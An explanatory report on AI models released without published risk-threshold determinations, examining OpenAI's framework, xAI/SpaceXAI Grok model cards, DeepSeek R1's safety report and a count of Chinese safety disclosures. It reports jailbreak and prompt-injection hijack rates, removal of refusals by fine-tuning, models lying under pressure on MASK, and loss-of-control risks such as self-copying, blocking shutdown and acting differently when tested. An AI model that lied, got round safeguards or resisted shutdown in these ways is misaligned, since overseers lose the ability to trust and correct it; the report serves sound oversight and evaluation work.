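# AI models released without published risk-threshold findings, and the outside tests used in their place

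## What a threshold determination is and how a release can lack one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Some companies test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network, and publish their conclusions. Other companies have released strong models without publishing a conclusion, or with one that nobody outside the company can check. The best-known cases are R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (January 2025), and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (July 2025). Rival researchers, security firms, government institutes and non-profit groups have run their own tests on such models. How well these tests can replace a missing conclusion depends on what a proper conclusion contains.

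### Frameworks, thresholds and model cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, the developer lists the capabilities it worries about, sets a level for each, and states what follows when a model reaches that level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published one after the 2024 international AI safety summit in Seoul. Companies use different names for these documents ("preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy", "frontier safety framework"), but they are all of the same kind.

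A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse of a capability, including training the model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users and controlling who gets an account. The threshold concerns what a model knows and can do, and a model that declines every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them.

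OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This difference is usually called uplift, the amount by which a model improves someone's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. OpenAI used the term "novice uplift" to describe its concern when it warned that its next models might reach the High level (Fortune, 2025).

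The result should appear in the model card, which some developers call a system card and which reports a model's tests and safeguards. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes these cards as standard practice among leading laboratories. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond the High threshold, the company must also describe its safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

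In the United States, all of this rested on voluntary promises until California passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its heavier duties apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or more (MultiState, 2025). Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The section does not explicitly require a verdict on each threshold, though a developer whose framework calls for one would presumably have to summarise it. Grok 4 and R1 were both released before the law took effect.

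### The four parts of a determination

A threshold determination is a stated conclusion, with its grounds, about whether a named model has reached a named capability threshold. For example, in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded after further evaluations that its model Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

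A reader needs four things to judge whether a release was reasonable: a threshold tied to a way harm could happen, a measurement of the model's ability with its safeguards off, a rule that turns the measurement into a verdict, and a judgement of the risk that remains with the safeguards on. OpenAI's phrase "capability threshold determination" covers the verdict on capability, so a reader also needs the separate Safeguards Report, which deals with the remaining risk.

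OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a causal path from that ability to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the High biology level, the path is that a model helps novices succeed who otherwise could not have, and attacks by non-state groups using known agents become more frequent as a result. Each step is open to dispute. For example, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

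Developers also choose how much harm counts as severe. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European law. It repeats the High biology wording almost word for word as "Tier 2", but its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A threshold's wording can also be vague enough that people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cybersecurity level vague, and objects that it depends on "automating" attacks when a model might give human attackers enormous help well before it automates anything.

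Testers have to measure a model's ability with safeguards off because a refusal hides ability without removing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear demonstration using gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On one set of long-form biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The team then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%, and training it on biology problems with access to a web browser. It then beat the human experts on the same questions, though it still fell short of them at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

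Besides switching off refusals, OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, the best available "scaffolding" (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps) and, if the company means to release the weights, further training of the kind an attacker might do. This effort is generally called elicitation. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since somebody may later find a better way to draw it out.

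The decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold relies more on judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The results go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. The framework says the group's finding reflects "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

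The tests are better evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. A model that does badly on a well-elicited cybersecurity test very probably lacks skills that a real attack needs, as Wallace and colleagues point out, but a model that does well may still fall short of High. The *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI therefore sometimes treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot show otherwise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI made the firmer finding that it believed Astra met the threshold. Either finding brings in the stronger safeguards.

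Stelling and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets pairs of conditions. If a measured indicator of danger reaches one value, a measured indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another, and if it cannot, development or deployment stops. OpenAI's procedure leaves much more to the panel. The consequences of a verdict can also change while the company is applying them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but while it was weighing Astra's status, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

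Last, the developer judges the residual risk. OpenAI's framework lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. OpenAI relies heavily on the third claim for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated the model Critical and released it in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. All three claims are weak for an open-weight model, because users can train away its refusals and the developer cannot monitor or cut off copies running on other people's machines. Wallace and colleagues therefore put more weight on how much gpt-oss adds to what other models already offer.

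Because of that comparison, a company that doesn't publish a determination can make it harder for other companies to assess risk. When OpenAI's panel judges residual risk, it considers other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. This would be hard to confirm if the rival had published no determination for its model.

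### Four kinds of shortfall

The clearest case of a missing threshold determination is a release with no document at all. When Nolan wrote about Grok 4 in July 2025, for example, xAI had published no system card for it and did not answer questions about whether one existed.

A developer can also publish the document after releasing the model. Nolan notes that both Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing the accompanying cards. This is a milder fault, but until the document is published, people use the model without knowing what its developer found, and if the weights are open, the developer can no longer recall the model.

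A release can also lack a threshold determination because it reports test scores without drawing a conclusion from them. The gpt-oss paper reports many results in biology and cybersecurity but states that it does not aim to make a final determination of the model's risk level. That is fine for a research paper, since OpenAI makes that decision through a separate process. But if a developer released a model with only a table of similar results, readers would have to guess the developer's conclusion about the model's risk level.

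Last, a release can state a conclusion without a criterion. A hypothetical card might call a model's biological risk "acceptable" under a policy that never defines acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds in the twelve frameworks often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scoring criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Still, their findings show that lacking a criterion is a matter of degree, and even a careful determination that ends in "holistic judgment" lacks one to some extent.

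### Unpublished work and work never done

None of these shortfalls shows that a developer failed to test. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the claim that the company had done no safety testing on Grok 4. According to Nolan, he wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results. If he is right, xAI has test results and perhaps a threshold determination, but neither is public.

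California law also allows risk assessments to go unpublished. It requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. In the documents they do publish, developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. A regulator may therefore know things about a model that do not appear in any published card. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's written commitment may not reflect what it does.

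An outsider who tests one of these models usually cannot find out what the developer did in private, but can try to rebuild the determination from scratch. The question for every outside assessment is therefore which of the four parts someone other than the developer can supply. The threshold is easy, since anyone can apply OpenAI's wording to Grok or R1, but measurement is harder. Wallace and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 and another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2, through several of the same biology tests as gpt-oss. They did not give either model the extra training that gpt-oss received, so they say their results underestimate what both could do at worst. They make no determination about either model. To make one, an outsider would need a rule for interpreting the scores. Judging the remaining risk would also require some knowledge of the filters, monitoring and account checks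 around the model, which are mostly hidden when the model runs on its developer's own servers.

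## What xAI published about the Grok models

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days later, and concludes that with its safeguards the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". Loss of control covers cases where an AI system escapes the direction of the people running it, for example by copying itself to computers they cannot reach. xAI published a fair number of test results alongside this verdict, but no rule that leads from the results to the word "low".

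### The Grok 4 verdict

The missing rule matters most in biology. xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards to measure what the model knew, as a proper determination requires, and found that it beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. The company called this its area of highest concern, but said a high score means more ability to help someone build a weapon, not necessarily more risk. That is fair, since refusals and filters can keep the model's knowledge from users, but it means the "low risk" verdict depends on how well those safeguards work.

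xAI reported that Grok 4 answered none of its harmful test requests, and at most 1% of them after a jailbreak (an input designed to get around refusals). It gave no results for the filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. A commentary titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* complains that xAI explained neither what these filters were nor how good they were, and calls the company's claims about its safeguards dubious.

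xAI's earlier refusal figures also covered only English prompts, although the company had written its harmful requests in six languages. It acknowledged this in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025). When xAI tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the model answered 5% of the requests in its quick mode and 7% when it reasoned first. The card gives no corrected figure for Grok 4.

On cyberattacks, xAI reported one test of its own in which Grok 4 acted as a hacker. The model solved 43% of the 40 practice challenges. On the more important question of whether it could carry out a whole attack, xAI relied on "third-party testing", which it said put Grok 4 below a human professional. The company did not name the tester, describe the tasks or give a score. Yet it used this finding to justify using only ordinary refusals against cyberattacks, without the special filters it had for biology and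 chemistry.

xAI ran no tests of radiological or nuclear capability. Its reasons were that governments restrict the relevant information, so the model had probably never seen it, and that controls on nuclear materials make a weapon hard to build in any case. This is a reasonable argument about nuclear bombs. It is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need the same ingredients or the same secrets.

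### Two numerical limits

The Grok 4 card refers to a Risk Management Framework, the safety policy that xAI published in August 2025. A later version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of xAI (2025), has a last-updated date of 30 December. It contains two numerical thresholds for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
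- The model must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

xAI wrote that it planned to add more. The framework has no number for cyberattacks, where the company again cites independent assessments without naming the assessors, and none for radiological or nuclear weapons, where it considers the risk acceptable. It also quotes California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, but the figures in that definition describe the size of a disaster and don't help anyone decide whether a particular model could cause one.

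Of xAI's two limits, the one on restricted questions measures refusals and filters, and the MASK limit measures a model's tendency to lie. Neither is a capability threshold. A successor that knew far more would still pass the first limit if it declined restricted questions just as often. The framework does not define a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking, so xAI could meet both limits without deciding whether a model had reached one.

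A limit on answers still has some value because Grok 4 runs on xAI's own servers, and the harm users can do with it depends more on what it tells them than on what it knows. But nobody outside xAI can run the private test set, and the framework does not specify whether the limit must hold when someone is trying to break the safeguards, which could make a large difference. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions came with a prompt injection (text containing unauthorized instructions to the system), the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. These aren't answer rates, because the model may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses.

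xAI's MASK limit is harder to defend, because a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would meet it. For each of the test's 1,000 questions, testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and record what it says, then ask about the same matter neutrally to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

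Meeting even a much stricter limit would be little evidence about loss of control, the risk the limit is supposed to address. xAI describes that risk as involving a model that can hack, copy itself secretly or prevent a shutdown. MASK doesn't test any of these abilities, or whether a model would work against its operators during a long task. A model could be perfectly honest on MASK and still be dangerous with access to a company's servers. It could also score badly because it plays a role when a user asks it to. xAI concedes in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that realistic tests are hard to build.

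The score is also easy to change. Grok 4's 43% dishonesty rate was measured with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) telling it to be honest, and xAI found that these instructions sharply reduced lying. Still, the limit is a clear number on a public test, so anyone can see when a model exceeds it.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), from 26 August, covers a fast programming model that missed the company's target for dishonesty soon after it was set, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since it had taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. xAI did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It again judged the overall risk to be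 low, mainly because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

The argument from weaker capabilities is reasonable for misuse. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on the virology test, for instance, against 60% or more for Grok 4. The argument about coding is less convincing. Elsewhere in the same card, xAI said it ran most of the Grok 4 tests on the model because people could use it for general chat. A coding model also acts more independently than a chatbot, since it edits files and runs commands, and users have to rely on its account of what it did. If dishonesty matters for loss of control at all, it should matter for a coding model. In another of xAI's tests, attackers who planted instructions hijacked the model in 26.9% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

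Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the policy xAI had published that same month, citing company documents and AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks developers' safety practices. The violation was presumably the dishonesty rate, which is well above one in two. Breaking the policy had no legal consequence at the time, but Drew pointed out that SB 53, which California's governor had just signed, would require the largest companies to follow their own policies.

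The December framework does not exempt coding models from the MASK limit, but xAI wrote in it that the benefits of some kinds of release could conceivably outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. This clause allows xAI to release a model under the policy even if the model misses a limit.

### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September and covers a cheaper version of Grok 4. Grok 4.1 came in November. Its card has no overall verdict on risk, not even "low". It reports MASK dishonesty rates of 49% for the version that reasons first and 46% for the one that doesn't, both higher than Grok 4's. The first figure is so close to the limit that the test can't really separate them: with 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. xAI did not mention the limit when it reported the scores.

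SB 53 was in force by the date of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), 7 April, and the company described its testing as following its framework. The card's wording comes closer to a threshold finding. xAI wrote that it was releasing the model "with safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold", such as refusal training. It did not say what the threshold was, which risk it applied to or whether Grok 4.20 had reached it.

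xAI concluded from comparisons with other models that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations, and that it did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it did not outperform the best existing models on a hacking test. Such comparisons can't show that a model's risk is below a fixed level, since those other models may already be above it. And if each model is only slightly riskier than the last, every release passes, even though the tenth may be much more dangerous than the first.

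Some of the card's figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim of no added risk. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, which tests models that can use tools, while Grok 4 had complied with 14%. Planted instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33% of attempts. xAI acknowledged that the model had become more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, and described this as a side effect of following instructions better. But the company's own audit found less sabotage in Grok 4.20 than in Grok 4, and the newer model did better on MASK, though xAI had changed the test.

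xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming, which is more outside access than the Grok 4 card describes. But xAI did not name the evaluators or publish their findings, and they did not test the version it released.

### "Sub-threshold" biological knowledge

In June 2026, the company replaced its framework again. The new one, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and describes a more thorough process. xAI commits to assessing each frontier model fully at least once a year, estimating the probability and severity of each major risk, and releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The framework also adds harmful manipulation to its list of main risks. But it drops both numerical limits and replaces them with nothing measurable. The company says it reviews "risk tiers" for each category and applies safety margins,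 but doesn't describe any tier or margin. It bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence.

xAI's framework describes frontier models equipped with tools as already able to give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, exploit development and planning operations. At OpenAI, a claim like this about a particular model would raise the question of whether it had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but xAI's framework has no corresponding level. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole industry. It found that xAI and four other companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

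Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, eight days after the new framework took effect. By then the company had been acquired by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was calling itself SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. It describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", indicating "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor".

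No threshold in either framework matches that phrase. The December limit on restricted questions concerned refusals, and the June framework sets no limit on a model's biological knowledge. SpaceXAI called several of its biology tests "safety-threshold evaluations" but did not say what score would cross the threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, in the same range as the Grok 4 results that had worried xAI a year earlier.

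SpaceXAI's conclusion is about an "already-trained actor", while OpenAI's High level in biology is about novices. A model might add little for a virologist but a great deal for a student, who has more to learn. Even if SpaceXAI is right about trained people, its conclusion doesn't show whether the model would meet OpenAI's threshold.

Within a week, SpaceXAI changed its account of how it had run some of the tests. The first version of the card said the company had measured scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with its safeguards on. SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, gives the same scores but says the company ran the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The company may have corrected a mistaken description, and safeguards may make no difference to multiple-choice answers. But readers need to know whether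 the safeguards were on to interpret the scores, and the revised card doesn't explain the change.

The same revision changed a comparison on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. In the first version, Grok 4.5 led with 80.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0% because it refused the tasks. The revised version gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1%, from Anthropic's own tests, and adds two models that scored higher than Grok 4.5.

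SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the launch date, 12 August, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms. In the card, the company made its most specific claim so far, that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. It said the framework defines these thresholds and cited the June document, which names the areas of risk but has no scores or descriptions of ability to compare with Grok 4.6's results. The company may have defined the thresholds internally, but readers cannot check the claim against the document it cited.

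SpaceXAI revised the card on 17 August, five days after publishing it. The changelog lists corrected results on four tests: HackerBench (which measures both hacking help and refusals), MASK, a test of responses to people at risk of self-harm, and a benchmark of legal work. The first three concern safety. The revised card does not show the old figures next to the new ones, so the size of the errors is unclear. Publishing a changelog is still better practice than changing the numbers silently, and the Grok 4.5 revision had no changelog.

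The history of MASK shows how little the cards allow a reader to compare one model with the next.

| Model and date of card | MASK dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Stated conclusion on risk or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | Original | "Low risk" |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | Original | "Low risk" |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% and 46% | Original | No overall verdict |
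| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | Modified | Safeguards suit an unstated "capability threshold" |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% | "Rectified" | "Sub-threshold" in biology and chemistry |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 (revised) | 1.90% | "Rectified" | Below the framework's "safety thresholds" in biology and chemistry |

The fall in the rate of lying from 49% to under 1% is partly due to a change in scoring. The rectified version no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, since role-play is not deception, but the cards don't show how much of the fall it accounts for. SpaceXAI also changed how it used the score. In December, a rate below one in two was a condition of release. In the Grok 4.5 card, the company called the rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

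Grok's safeguards can also change after launch, so the refusal rates in a launch card may not describe the model people are using a few weeks later. In a later post about biology, SpaceXAI wrote that it considers refusing useful research as serious a risk as helping someone with malicious aims. It linked to a LatchBio test of whether a model refuses disguised dangerous requests while still helping with routine research. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that the version of Grok 4.6 in service at the time did better than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than the earlier versions.

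### Publication duties in California and the European Union

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish basic information about a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, including the languages the model supports, its kinds of output and its intended uses. The Grok 4.20 card has short passages on each of these. A large developer's summary of its risk assessments must also describe how far outside evaluators took part, but it need not name them. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, for up to $1 million per violation.

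In the December framework, xAI states that it complies with the law. The documents alone don't show whether it has met every duty since then. The Grok 4.5 card is dated six days after the launch, but a developer may put the required information in a document other than a model card. The June framework does not explain why xAI dropped the two numerical limits, but the company could have published its justification separately. No authority is known to have found that xAI breached SB 53.

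Under European rules, AI developers disclose more to regulators than to the public. Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally also give the office a report on the model's serious risks and why it considers them acceptable. It must publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks. xAI's June framework cites this chapter and uses its terms, including "systemic risk", so the missing tiers could exist in a version that only regulators have.

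xAI has also gone to court over a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The disclosure that xAI attached to its December framework is very general. It mentions public internet data, user data and "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (the word fragments that a model reads), but does not name a single dataset.

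The suit does not challenge SB 53, but a ruling could affect that law. If a court decided that California cannot make a developer reveal commercially valuable information, companies could try the same argument against SB 53's requirement to publish risk assessments. The argument would be weaker there because SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets. A ruling that the state cannot compel a company to describe its own products would threaten SB 53 more, because a summary of a model's catastrophic risks is such a description.

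## What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 without stating how risky the model was, even in terms as vague as xAI's "low". The licence let anyone copy and reuse the model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Eight months after the release, the company published a safety report that covers how often R1 gives harmful answers, but not how much those answers could help someone carry out an attack.

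### The January 2025 paper on R1

DeepSeek's launch paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is mainly about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and covers safety only briefly. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for being harmless as well as helpful, and judged the whole response, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 63.7% on a set of factual questions in Chinese, below the company's earlier model V3, mainly because safety training led it to refuse some of them. Without that training, DeepSeek wrote, R1 could have scored over 70%.

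DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse some requests, and it noticed the effect of that training on an ordinary test. But the 20 or so benchmarks in the paper cover knowledge, reading, writing, programming and mathematics. None measures dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks, even though DeepSeek claimed that R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time.

### The safety report in *Nature*

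In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a safety report in its supplementary material. DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety without a filter was "generally at a moderate level", comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged R1's safety "superior" with a filter around the model.

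The filter runs on DeepSeek's official service. It checks each user message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with written safety standards. The standards forbid, among other things, advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals. V3's review then determines whether the service withdraws the answer. A dangerous request that avoids all the keywords would presumably never reach V3.

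DeepSeek tested R1 on six public sets of safety questions, on subjects such as fraud, self-harm, social bias and violence. It took the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent testing platform, and ran the other two itself. It also wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It translated this set into 50 languages for a separate test. To test jailbreaks, it combined its own questions with 2,232 templates designed to get around refusals. A version of GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek found that these grades matched human judgement more than 95% of the time in a sample.

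The results on DeepSeek's own questions depend heavily on the filter.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
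| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o is accurate for plain questions and for the test in 50 languages, where R1 without its filter got a safety score of 74.2% and GPT-4o got 75.2%. It is not accurate for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek notes that the other companies' figures include any filters those companies use, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to R1 as engineering. But it is the right comparison for judging risk, because anyone can run R1 without a filter and the public cannot do that with GPT-4o. DeepSeek advised other companies that offer R1 to add a similar filter, but a malicious user with a private copy has no reason to add one.

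R1 without its filter also scored only 35% for safety on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. DeepSeek attributed the low score to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright is only one of the four areas HarmBench covers, so it probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The score rose to 58% when DeepSeek hid the model's written reasoning from the grader. This suggests that the reasoning, which someone running a copy of R1 can read, often contained harmful material even when the final answer did not.

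DeepSeek also wrote that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about crime. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them with the filter, a lower rate than any other company's model, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate in the comparison. DeepSeek did publish the unfiltered figures itself, including the very unflattering one for jailbreaks.

These tests all measure whether a model gives unsafe answers, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. The grader did not judge whether an answer would work, so a useless recipe for a poison and a correct one would both count against the model. A model could do badly on every test in the report and still lack the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon.

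In the ethics statement of the *Nature* article, DeepSeek wrote that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning makes such plans more practical. It added that further training could remove the protections from a public model. The claim about reasoning is a claim about uplift, which DeepSeek did not measure. If the claim is true, it weakens the comparison with GPT-4o, because when two models give unsafe answers equally often, the one with better answers is more dangerous.

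The words "moderate" and "superior" rank R1 against other models, not against a capability threshold, so the report contains no threshold determination.

### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of how often Chinese developers release any safety results. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

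SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. For the remaining 13, the companies had presumably written something about safety that was too general to count as a result.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were public. SemiAnalysis then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained a model safely or evaluated it.

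This is a low standard for studying thresholds, because a toxicity score counts as much as a test of bioweapons knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 report would presumably count as a disclosure, but it came too late to be among the nine. The share of releases with a published dangerous-capability result is at most 3.6%, the figure SemiAnalysis found for all safety results, and is probably much lower.

In another way, the count makes the companies look worse, because SemiAnalysis treated each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not extend a main model's results to its variants. When DeepSeek launched R1, it released eight models together: R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. If it had published a full safety report on R1 that day and nothing on the other seven, it would have scored one in eight, or 12.5%, despite covering its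 most important model.

The strict rule makes sense because variants can behave differently. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the six smaller models, so they never went through the stage in which it rewarded R1 for being harmless. R1's refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of theirs. But companies name their models differently and divide them into different numbers of versions, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to use the percentages to rank companies by safety.

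SemiAnalysis also did not conclude that the companies had skipped testing, since its count measures only what an outside reader can check.

The report has no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show the size of the gap between the two countries. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches. But counting every American model variant under the same rules would probably give a lower share than most people expect, and the count would list Grok 4 as having no result at launch.

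### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

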